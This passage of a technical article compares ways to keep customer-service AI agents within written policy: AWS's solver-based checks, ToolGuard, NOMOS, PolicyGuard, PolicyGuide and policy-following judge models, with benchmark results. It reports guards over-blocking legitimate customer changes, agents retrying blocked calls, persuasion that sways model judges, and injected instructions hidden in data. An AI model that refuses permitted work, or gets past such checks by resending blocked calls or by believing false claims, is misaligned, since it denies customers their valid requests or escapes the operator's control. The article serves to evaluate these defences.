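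The service returns the ambiguous finding when too few translations agree. Three language models each translate the exchange, and the solver checks which translations imply the same claim. Suppose the shop's policy also has a variable for the order price. Given "Your $250 order qualifies for a refund", two models might set the refund to $250 while the third sets only the order price. The first reading scores 2/3 and the second 1/3. By default all three models have to agree, so the service returns both readings without a verdict. The operator can lower the threshold to get more verdicts, at the risk of more wrong ones.

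This comparison catches a mistake made by one model but not a mistake made by all three, which can happen when a variable's description is misleading.

### Where "up to 99%" comes from

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) launched the service in August 2025 without explaining how anyone had measured the figure. The likely source is the research paper. Its first version, by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), reported 99.2% for a measure called soundness, and the later version by An and colleagues reports 99.4%. Soundness is

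1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)

This isn't accuracy in the ordinary sense. A checker that approved nothing would score 100%.

An and colleagues started with ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents with answers written by people. They created bad answers by removing a necessary condition, reversing the answer or merging contradictory ones, and kept 14 questions that the documents don't answer. This gave 377 correct answers and 186 others. They ran each one through the service three times, which produced 1,689 decisions. Nobody had corrected the translated policies.

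The service approved 179 of the 1,689 answers, and 10 of those were wrong. The 99.4% figure comes from dividing those 10 errors by all 1,689 answers, which gives an error rate of 0.6%. Among the approved answers alone, the error rate was 5.6%, or about one in 18. The service declined to approve the other 1,510 answers (89%), including 962 that were correct. An and colleagues don't separate the answers declined because the solver found a contradiction from those declined because the models disagreed about the translation. As a rough estimate of the effect of disagreement, requiring three models to agree cut approvals by almost half, from 344 with a single translation to 179.

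| Checker | Approvals | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that were wrong | Correct answers approved | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, all three translations agree | 179 | 10 | 5.6% | 14.9% | 99.4% |
| AWS, two of three agree | 205 | 14 | 6.8% | 16.9% | 99.2% |
| AWS, one translation | 344 | 27 | 7.8% | 28.0% | 98.4% |
| Model judge, three unanimous votes | 396 | 30 | 7.6% | 32.4% | 98.2% |
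| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 671 | 49 | 7.3% | 55.0% | 97.1% |
| LINC, an earlier logic-based system | 76 | 1 | 1.3% | 6.6% | 99.9% |

An and colleagues defend the measure by saying that their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely a request is to result in a wrong approval. By this measure, the AWS service does much better than the judges, with 6 wrong approvals per 1,000 requests compared with 29 for Sonnet 4.5.

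Much of this difference, however, comes from the AWS service approving fewer answers. Discarding four out of five of Sonnet 4.5's approvals at random would leave about 10 wrong approvals and 124 correct ones, compared with 10 and 169 for the AWS service. The service still does better than random discarding, but by much less than the soundness figures suggest. The bad answers were also artificial, as An and colleagues acknowledge, and a chatbot's real mistakes may be easier or harder to catch.

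Human correction seems to help. On 62 test items about the Ryanair policy, the uncorrected translation approved 11 of 44 correct answers and 2 of 18 wrong ones. After correction, it approved 20 of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. The evidence is weak because the test included only 18 wrong answers and only about a third of the items were held out while people revised the policy.

Rewriting answers also raised the approval rate on policies from six businesses, from 9% at first to 46% after three rounds. Within five rounds, 83% of the invalid answers and 69% of the satisfiable ones became valid, but only 25% of the ambiguous ones and none of the impossible ones did. A fault in the translated policy often causes these last two results, so rewriting the answer does little good.

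Rewriting an answer until a checker approves it risks favouring answers that the checker approves by mistake. In a test on 522 ConditionalQA items, ten rounds of rewriting raised the number of approved answers from 55 to 123. A separate fact-checking judge, which also makes mistakes, would have rejected roughly a quarter of those 123. The AWS service was still far stricter than its rivals. For the 14 questions with no answer in the documents, it ended up approving one rewritten answer, while the other checkers approved between 9 and 14.

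### What a valid finding leaves out

A valid finding covers only what the policy's variables can express. In an example from AWS, a student claims, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether the note is fake, the service may find the claim valid. It will probably list "fake doctor's note" among the parts it couldn't translate, so operators need to read that list as well as the verdict.

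The shop's assistant might write, "You can have $150 back, and I'll throw in a free lamp for your trouble." The refund is valid, but the lamp breaks the promise rule, and the policy has no variable for lamps. The shop could add a variable called `offersException`, but then a language model would have to decide whether each sentence offers an exception, and the solver could only repeat that decision.

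The service also takes its premises from the conversation. If the customer writes that a manager has already approved the $250, the translation sets managerApproved to true and the solver finds the refund valid. AWS warns that the service checks whatever text it receives and doesn't protect against manipulated input. The shop's refund tool still has to look up the approval itself.

The service works only in English, and each source document can have at most 50,000 characters, though operators can merge several documents into one policy. The additions of 2025 and 2026 improve the policies, but the service still doesn't block anything itself. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes AWS's newer Greenlight service, which does block, but acts on tool calls.

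### Waiting for the whole answer

The service needs a complete answer, so the customer sees nothing until the check is over. An and colleagues report an average delay of 5 to 15 seconds per check, because of the three translations. If the assistant takes two seconds to write a message, the customer waits 7 to 17 seconds instead of starting to read almost at once. One rewrite doubles the wait to between 14 and 34 seconds. A shop could keep the delay tolerable by checking only messages that mention refunds.

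Guard models that process text as it streams avoid most of this wait. They are classifiers, often small language models, that score the text as it appears and stop it when the score crosses a threshold. This means they have to classify unfinished sentences. The assistant's corrected answer, "You can have the full $250 back once a manager approves it," matches the forbidden promise exactly up to the word "back". A guard that stops the text there blocks a permitted answer, but if it waits and the sentence ends there, the customer has already read the promise.

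Releasing the text one sentence at a time solves this case with a short delay, but the condition might come in the next sentence. Whatever the unit of text, the guard gives a score based on patterns in its training and doesn't list the rules that justify it. That may be good enough for insults or threats, which a reader can often recognise within a few words. A refund promise can depend on its last clause, so there is more reason to hold it back.

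*VERAFI* (2025), a system for financial questions, puts the translated rules into the agent's prompt, in both logic and plain English, and doesn't check the finished answer against them. The customer doesn't wait for a check, but the agent can ignore these rules like any others in its prompt.

### Making the translations more faithful

*PolicyLLM* (2026) takes a similar approach to AWS. It turns a written policy into decision graphs, validates them with a solver, and applies them to a model's output, recording every decision in a tamper-evident log. On a test of policy compliance, its recall of 0.72 and precision of 0.77 were the best of ten methods, but even with a solver they fall well short of a guarantee. If these figures refer to breaches, as such scores usually do, it missed 28% of them, and 23% of its alarms were false. The figures aren't comparable with those from AWS, where recall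 means the share of correct answers approved.

Other recent work tries to improve the translation itself. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) starts from the observation that a translated rule that software will enforce need not match its author's intention exactly, as long as it is at least as strict. The shop's $200 limit could apply to each payment, the total per order, or the total per customer. If the shop means the total per order, a per-payment limit would allow two $125 refunds on the same order, while a per-customer limit would block some permitted refunds but never break the rule.

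In their method, a model proposes several formulas and a solver orders them from strict to loose. The search starts from the strictest formulas that satisfy the rule. At each step towards a looser one, a model checks whether the extra cases the looser formula would allow still comply. If the model wrongly rejects them, the search stops early with a formula that blocks some compliant cases. A violation can get through only if the model wrongly accepts them.

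For the 20 security requirements that experts reviewed, this method never chose a formula that was too loose, while taking the most common translation did so for five. Among another 152 requirements, Acar and Goldweber confirmed three unsafe choices, but they inspected only choices that a model had flagged, so there may be more. The comparison suggests that relying on agreement between translations can be unsafe, although AWS's default of requiring all three models to agree is stricter than a majority vote.

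*FOL-Proof* (2026) checks a formula against readings of the sentence that it derives by linguistic analysis, and abstains when it can't reach a conclusion. This should catch a formula that distorts the sentence, but it would help less with Ryanair's five-hour clause, because both readings are admissible and the method could certify either.

*NeuroSTAR* (2026) has several models write formulas and uses differences in the formulas' meaning to guide revisions. Its developers first removed 48% of the existing test data because it was ambiguous or inconsistent, which casts some doubt on older accuracy figures from those tests. NeuroSTAR got 96.4% and 100% of the formulas right on two strictly filtered sets. It did worse on driving law, mainly because the vocabulary lacked terms for what the law described, which is also why the fake doctor's note gets past AWS's service.

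A missing distinction can also let an answer get past the refund cap. Suppose the shop means its $200 limit to apply to each order, and the assistant drafts, "I'll refund $125 today and the other $125 tomorrow." The models could translate this as two claims, each with a refundAmount of 125. The solver would correctly prove both valid, even though the refunds total $250, because it checks only the translations. The translated policy doesn't specify that the limit applies per order, and the translated answer doesn't connect the two payments.

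## Code guards and model judges on the same airline policy

ToolGuard, developed at IBM, translates a policy document into ordinary Python code rather than formal logic, and runs that code before each tool call. PolicyGuard has a second language model read the conversation and decide whether to allow the call. Kang and colleagues, who built PolicyGuard, ran both on the airline policy in *τ²-bench*, the customer service test described earlier.

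### A Python check for every tool

Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, describe how ToolGuard prepares its checks before deployment:

1. A language model reads the policy document and the tool descriptions and lists the rules that apply to each tool. The airline's rules about the 24-hour window, travel insurance and the customer's confirmation, for instance, all belong to the tool that cancels a reservation.
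2. The model splits compound rules into single ones and sets aside any that a program couldn't check before the call.
3. It writes examples of requests that comply with each rule and requests that break it. A person can correct the rules and examples at this point.
4. A model turns the examples into software tests, writes the Python guard, and revises it until it passes the tests or runs out of attempts.

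For the shop's record rule, a simplified guard could look like this:

```python
def guard_refund(args, tools):
    order = tools.get_order(args["order_id"])
    customer = tools.get_customer(order["customer_id"])
    allowed = [order["paid_with"]] + customer["gift_cards"]
    if args["method"] not in allowed:
        raise PolicyViolationException(
            "Refund only to the original payment method "
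            "or an existing gift card."
        )
```

The guard looks up the order and the customer, lists the permitted payment methods and checks whether the proposed one is among them. If it isn't, the guard raises an exception that stops the refund, and the agent receives the exception's message and has to revise its plan. Unlike Agent-C's version of the rule, this guard would also stop a refund to an invented gift card.

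A programmer can read this guard in a minute, but the models made mistakes both in linking policy passages to tools and in writing the guards. GPT-4o found 77% of the passages that Zwerdling and colleagues had linked to tools by hand. Missing a passage is worse than including an unnecessary one, because a reviewer can delete a wrong rule more easily than notice an absent one. GPT-4.1 then wrote guards from the handmade list, and these passed an average of 82% of 61 handwritten tests, with scores from 54% to 100%. With GPT-4o's list, the average was 75%. The guards failed more often on permitted calls than on forbidden ones, because code the model had invented stopped the guards before they could finish.

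According to the documentation of the released software, *Policy adherence code generation for guarding AI agent tools*, operators should have a person review the generated rules before any code is written from them. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* offers ToolGuard as a ready-made component for agent workflows.

Zwerdling and colleagues tested the fully automatic version on the 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. The average success rate rose from 45% to 68.5%, and the share of tasks the agent got right in all ten attempts rose from 23% to 50%. Showing the agent the whole policy again before each action raised that share only to 27%. But a guard that blocked every change would also have done well on these tasks, so the test could detect little over-blocking.

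### Rules that a program can check before use

Tests can find mistakes only in the cases they cover. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that uses a language model to extract rules from the policy, then checks those rules without a model. Each rule is data built from a fixed vocabulary of conditions, so a program can compare it with the tool definitions.

Many of the extracted rules could not have worked. The instruction to authenticate the user before any action became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools needed for authentication, so no conversation could have got past it. Another rule required the customer's confirmation before eight tools that only read data, so the agent would have needed permission to check a flight's status. Other rules referred to arguments that their tools didn't have. NOMOS repaired or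 rejected 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for the shop because of such faults.

A well-formed rule can still block too much. To find such rules, Yu and colleagues replay the rules over recorded conversations from an unguarded agent and count how often each rule would have stopped a call in a conversation that ended successfully. During development, one rule would have refused 95.9% of such calls. An operator with a few hundred old conversations could run the same test on any code guard, whether or not it uses NOMOS.

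In tests with a 26-billion-parameter agent, NOMOS cut the share of airline database changes that broke a rule from 66.3% (234 of 353) to 2.6% (3 of 116). The number of compliant changes fell only from 119 to 113, so the agent didn't become safer merely by doing less. If the policy is read as letting a single yes from the customer cover several changes, the share that broke a rule without NOMOS was 36.8% rather than 66.3%.

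The rules can still block legitimate requests. In a banking test where attackers hid instructions in the data the agent read, one rule allowed payments only to recipients the user had named or paid before. It blocked every payment to an attacker's account, but it also blocked payment of a real bill because the account number appeared only in the bill.

NOMOS decides within microseconds and makes no model calls once the rules exist. It governs only tool calls. Yu and colleagues explicitly exclude rules about what an agent may say, so NOMOS can't enforce the shop's rules on wording and promises.

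### A second model that reads the conversation

PolicyGuard checks calls to the six airline tools that can change the database. It does not check calls that only read data. For each proposed change, a second model, the judge, receives the call, the conversation so far (including tool results), the full policy text, and a checklist for that tool.

A language model writes the checklists in advance. The checklist for booking a flight includes whether the agent has searched for flights, offered travel insurance and received an answer, and obtained an explicit yes after listing all the booking details. The judge marks each item as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call. The checklist is only a guide, so the judge can pass a call with an unmet item if the policy doesn't require that item in the circumstances.

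When the judge blocks a call, it writes the agent one to three sentences of advice based on the conversation. If the agent tried to book without offering insurance, the advice would be to offer it and then ask for confirmation. The agent can usually follow this advice in its next message, but a guard that returns a fixed error leaves the agent to work out the missing step.

The judge's instructions also require it to rely only on facts confirmed by tool results, not on the customer's claims. A customer's yes still counts because it is a decision, which no database could confirm.

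### What the arguments leave out

Suppose an airline agent lists the details of a flight and the customer answers, "Let me ask my wife first." If the agent books anyway, it sends the same tool call it would have sent after a yes. The flight, passengers and payment method are correct, so a guard that receives only these arguments has to treat the two bookings alike.

Kang and colleagues prove how much this costs. Let p(H, A) be the probability that call A complies with the policy after history H. A guard has to estimate this probability, and its penalty is the squared difference between its estimate and the outcome, which is 1 if the call complied and 0 if it didn't. The lowest average penalty for a guard that receives only A is

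E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | A)]

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even for a guard that read everything. The second is the error added by ignoring the history, which is the variance of p across conversations that lead to the same call. If 80% of identical booking calls follow a clear yes and the others don't, p is always 1 or 0, so the first term is zero and the second is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A guard that sees only the call can do no better than estimate 0.8 every time, so it must either allow all the unconfirmed bookings or block all the confirmed ones.

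Kang and colleagues split the airline's policy into 43 requirements and classed 29, about two thirds, as procedural, meaning that checking them requires either the conversation or an earlier lookup. Obtaining confirmation is procedural, unlike the limit of five passengers per booking.

This count exaggerates the difficulty for ToolGuard. Ten of the 29 procedural requirements need only a lookup, such as checking whether a payment method is in the customer's profile, and ToolGuard's guards can do lookups themselves. Checking the other 19, or 44% of the whole policy, requires access to the conversation.

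A programmer can give code access to the conversation. Zwerdling and colleagues list the chat history among a guard's inputs, but the released software passes a guard only the tool's name, the arguments and access to other tools. NOMOS does record facts from the customer's messages, but interpreting those messages is harder. Kang and colleagues describe another system, PCAS, whose airline rules search messages for keywords, and note that this fails when people phrase things differently. For example, a search for "yes" would miss "go for it" but match "yes, but not on that card".

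### Fifty tasks, three models

The comparison used all 50 airline tasks, with four attempts at each. The judge was always the same model as the agent, so that a stronger judge couldn't make up for a weaker agent. GPT 5.4 wrote both ToolGuard's code and PolicyGuard's checklists, and ToolGuard started from a list of rules that people had checked. The table gives pass^4 and the number of tasks completed correctly in all four attempts.

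| Agent | Guard | Pass^4 | Correct refusals (of 24) | Correct changes (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | None | 46% | 18 | 5 |
| GPT 5.4 | ToolGuard | 52% | 21 | 5 |
| GPT 5.4 | PolicyGuard | 58% | 24 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 72% | 23 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ToolGuard | 58% | 24 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | PolicyGuard | 78% | 24 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 48% | 18 | 6 |
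| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ToolGuard | 44% | 19 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PolicyGuard | 60% | 24 | 6 |

PolicyGuard's advantage comes mostly from refusals. With all three models, the agents refused every forbidden request in all four attempts. On tasks that called for a change, PolicyGuard gained seven across the three models and lost five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Each task is worth two percentage points, so Sonnet 4.6's improvement from 72% to 78% amounts to three tasks. Kang and colleagues ran four more attempts with that model and found an average gain of 4 points per attempt, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 7.5. The evidence is stronger for the three models together, as agents with PolicyGuard passed 20 tasks that the unguarded agents failed and failed 5 that the unguarded agents passed. However, PolicyGuard's developers ran the comparison and had more reason to tune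 their own system than ToolGuard.

### Where ToolGuard lost tasks

Sonnet 4.6's drop from 72% to 58% under ToolGuard came entirely from over-blocking. The agent refused one more forbidden request reliably, but the number of legitimate changes it completed reliably fell from 13 to 5. ToolGuard blocked 78.5% of all the changes Sonnet 4.6 attempted, including repeated attempts, while PolicyGuard blocked 37.1%. (Some of the blocks were right even in tasks that called for a change, since an agent can propose the wrong one.)

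GPT 5.4 was affected too, but pass^4 doesn't show it. According to *PolicyGuide*, a later paper by the same three researchers, ToolGuard halved GPT 5.4's average success per attempt on tasks that called for a change, from 43% to 21%. GPT 5.4 reliably completed only five of these tasks, both with and without ToolGuard. An operator that looked only at pass^4 would conclude that the guard had helped, even though many more customers with valid requests were not getting the changes they needed.

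After a block, ToolGuard's fixed error messages often led agents to try again without fixing the real problem. With Sonnet 4.6, ToolGuard lengthened conversations that called for a change by 3.9 turns on average, compared with 1.7 for PolicyGuard. As a result, 200 Sonnet 4.6 conversations cost $58.76 with ToolGuard and $50.26 with PolicyGuard, even though ToolGuard's checks make no model calls.

Kang and colleagues attribute the Sonnet 4.6 result to the missing dialogue. Faulty code is another plausible cause, because a model wrote the guards and Zwerdling and colleagues had already found that model-written guards tend to fail on permitted calls. By contrast, the four handwritten checks that Reddy and colleagues added to the same airline test helped GPT-5.2. The Sonnet 4.6 result is therefore a good reason to test generated guards on legitimate requests before deploying them, but it is much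 weaker evidence against code guards in general.

### Hiding the dialogue from the judge

To find out whether PolicyGuard's judge used the conversation, Kang and colleagues removed all messages between the customer and the agent, leaving the tool calls and their results. They ran this test with GPT 5.4 and gave the judge the policy text but no checklist.

Without the dialogue, the judge let through no legitimate changes in 104 attempts. With the dialogue restored, the agent succeeded in 26% of those attempts. The judge did slightly better on forbidden requests without the dialogue (99% against 96%), as expected of a judge that blocks nearly everything.

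Much of this is due to the judge's instructions. The judge had to treat a required step as not done unless there was evidence of it, and without the dialogue it could never find a confirmation. A judge instructed to give the agent the benefit of the doubt would also have had to guess, but would presumably have let the unconfirmed changes through.

A judge with the dialogue and the policy still over-blocked badly, with a success rate of 26% on these tasks, compared with 43% for GPT 5.4 with no guard. Adding the checklist raised the rate to 44%. With the checklist but not the policy text, the rate was only 29% when any unmet item forced a block. The two seem to work best together because the checklist directs the judge to specific steps and the policy shows when a step doesn't apply.

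Kang and colleagues also tested GPT 5.4 without a separate judge, asking it to review its own proposed changes with the same policy and checklist. This raised pass^4 from 46% to 50%, compared with 58% for the separate judge.

### How judges fail

A model judge can apply a policy too literally. In one task, Gemini 2.5 Pro's judge rejected the customer's answer "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" because it wasn't the single word "yes". The agent completed this task in one of four attempts with the judge and in all four without a guard. In another task, the judge required the agent to formally offer insurance, with price and benefits, even though the customer had already declined it.

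A model judge can also accept a claim it should have checked. Sonnet 4.6's judge approved a payment because the agent said that a gift card with a $200 balance would cover $192. The mistake did no harm only because ordinary code in the airline's software then compared the balance with the payment. The balance was too low, so the software rejected the payment.

Some errors start in the checklist. When Kang and colleagues compared it with the policy, they found that it fully covered 34 of the 43 requirements, partly covered eight, and omitted one, the ban on changing cabin after part of the trip has been flown. The checklist also allowed three free bags in a case where the policy allows four. The judge also has the policy text but may still miss such conflicts.

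Persuasion can sway a model judge to some extent, but it never reaches a Python guard. When simulated customers insisted that a supervisor had already approved the request, the number of forbidden requests that GPT 5.4 with a judge refused in all four attempts fell from 24 to 21, still more than the 18 it refused without a judge.

Each check is also a model call. The median check took 7.9 seconds with GPT 5.4, 11.3 with Sonnet 4.6 and 19.2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each conversation had only about one check, so the extra cost with GPT 5.4 was roughly one cent. Using GPT 5.4-mini as the judge cut the median to 2.6 seconds, but pass^4 fell from 58% to 52%, the same as with ToolGuard. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt PolicyGuard for their own comparison, conversations took 74% longer with it.

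Finally, PolicyGuard's judge never checks a message that comes without a database change, such as a refund promise that the agent doesn't act on.

### Does the verdict depend on the rule?

A judge might reach the right verdict without using the rule. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VERDICT WITHOUT THE RULE* on cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy, such as data protection and finance. They kept each case the same but deleted the rule, replaced it with one from another area, or reversed it by changing "must" to "must not". Then they counted how often the verdict changed.

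With the rule in place, the four general-purpose models judged 90% to 92% of the cases correctly. Deleting the rule changed only 5% to 8% of their verdicts and moved their accuracy by no more than four points. Replacing it with a rule from an unrelated area changed only 8% to 12%. Asking the models to quote the relevant clause before deciding did not make any of them significantly more accurate, and it made one less accurate.

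One explanation is that the cases were easy. A model that has read about data protection law can recognise a violation from the facts alone. Sadhu and colleagues looked separately at the cases in which deleting the rule had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. There, an unrelated rule changed the verdict 73% to 100% of the time, so the models could follow a rule when they depended on it. (The selection partly builds in this result, because it keeps only cases where the verdict had already proved sensitive to the rule.)

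The study has limits that matter for an operator. Sadhu and colleagues ran all five models themselves, and all were open models, none of them frontier models. The standard prompt also cut each rule off after 300 characters, so it sometimes lacked the decisive clause to begin with. On a set of contract questions, where each answer depends more closely on the text supplied, the largest model's verdicts changed 32% of the time.

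A shop's rules should resemble the contract questions more than the data protection cases, because nobody can guess a $200 refund limit from general knowledge. But a judge might still apply a typical refund policy instead. The shop can test for this by having the judge check a $250 refund that no manager approved, first with the limit at $200 and then at $300. If the verdict doesn't change, the judge isn't using the limit.

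### Judges for any written policy

The fifth model in that study was Llama Guard, a safety classifier trained on 14 fixed categories of harmful content. When a regulation was substituted for one of those categories, it judged 51% of the cases correctly, barely better than a coin toss. Operators who want a small, specialised judge need one trained to apply rules that were not in its training data.

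Some models judge text against a written policy that the operator supplies with it, and the operator can change the policy without retraining the model. Examples include DynaGuard, which was one of the baselines for Agent-C, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, and AdaGuard, which a team at the bank Capital One introduced in 2026.

AdaGuard decides for each rule whether to reason before giving a verdict. During training, its developers compared its verdicts with and without reasoning and rewarded it most when reasoning had corrected a mistake. Near the end of training, reasoning corrected about 23% of the verdicts it was used for and made about 17% wrong.

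In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared these judges on policies that AdaGuard had not seen in training. The scores are F1, which combines missed violations and false alarms into one number, where 100 is perfect. The times are averages over all the tests in the paper.

| Judge | Parameters | F1 on unseen policies | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard, no reasoning | 8 billion | 79.6 | 2.3 |
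| gpt-oss-safeguard, low reasoning | 20 billion | 86.7 | 8.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, high reasoning | 20 billion | 77.7 | 63.0 |
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 4 billion | 86.6 | 2.6 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning where needed | 4 billion | 88.2 | 7.5 |
| Gemma 4, a general-purpose model | 26 billion | 88.8 | 3.9 |

Gemma 4 came first without special training as a guard, so AdaGuard's main benefit is that it needs a much smaller model. More reasoning made gpt-oss-safeguard slower and worse.

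The test favors AdaGuard because the same process generated its training data and the test policies. The policies come from public collections of harmful requests, and the judges assessed users' messages, whereas a shop would need to judge its own assistant's messages. A message like "I'm sure we can work something out for you" has little in common with a request for help with a crime, so the scores are weak evidence of how many forbidden promises such a judge would catch.

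A judge can over-block too. In the Agent-C tests, Qwen3-32B completed fewer retail tasks properly with DynaGuard than without it.

### Following the whole workflow

PolicyGuard hardly helped outside the airline. With GPT 5.4, it raised pass^4 from 59.6% to 60.5% in the shop and from 19.3% to 20.2% at the telecom company, which is one extra task in each. The telecom policy consists mainly of procedures for repairing a customer's phone connection, in which the agent must diagnose a problem, give an instruction and check the result, in that order. The agent can go wrong several times before it tries to change the database, and some repairs don't require a database change at all.

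PolicyGuide, which the same team presented in August 2026, keeps track of the whole procedure. A model first converts the policy into a graph, in which each point is a step or a decision and has a condition for when it is complete. The researchers checked the graphs against the policies but didn't edit them. Each time the customer writes, a judge takes these steps before the agent answers:

1. It works out which of the customer's requests are still open. A customer may ask for a refund and then add a question about another order.
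2. For each request, it starts from the saved position in the graph and moves forward through every step that the conversation or the tool results show to be complete.
3. At the first incomplete step, it stops and tells the agent what to do next.

The software, not the model, stores the positions, so a long conversation can't make the judge forget how far a request has got.

| Test, with GPT 5.4 | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
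|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

Pass^4 for the telecom company more than tripled. The gains for the other two policies were much smaller, probably because only about 4% to 5% of their requirements concern the order of steps, compared with over half of the telecom company's.

Both the graph and the separate judge contribute to PolicyGuide's performance. On 40 telecom tasks, PolicyGuide reached 67.5%. A judge given the policy text instead of the graph reached 35%, and an agent with the graph in its prompt but no judge reached 32.5%. PolicyGuide's drawback is that it requires a model call every time the customer writes, while PolicyGuard requires one only when the agent proposes a change.

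On the airline tasks, PolicyGuide reliably completed nine legitimate changes to PolicyGuard's five, but it reliably refused 22 of the 24 forbidden requests, while PolicyGuard refused all 24. PolicyGuide also blocks only the first unauthorised change after each customer message. It removes that call and gives the agent new advice, but if the agent ignores the advice and sends the same call again, the change goes through. A shop that used PolicyGuide for its assistant would therefore still want the Python guard in front of the refund tool.
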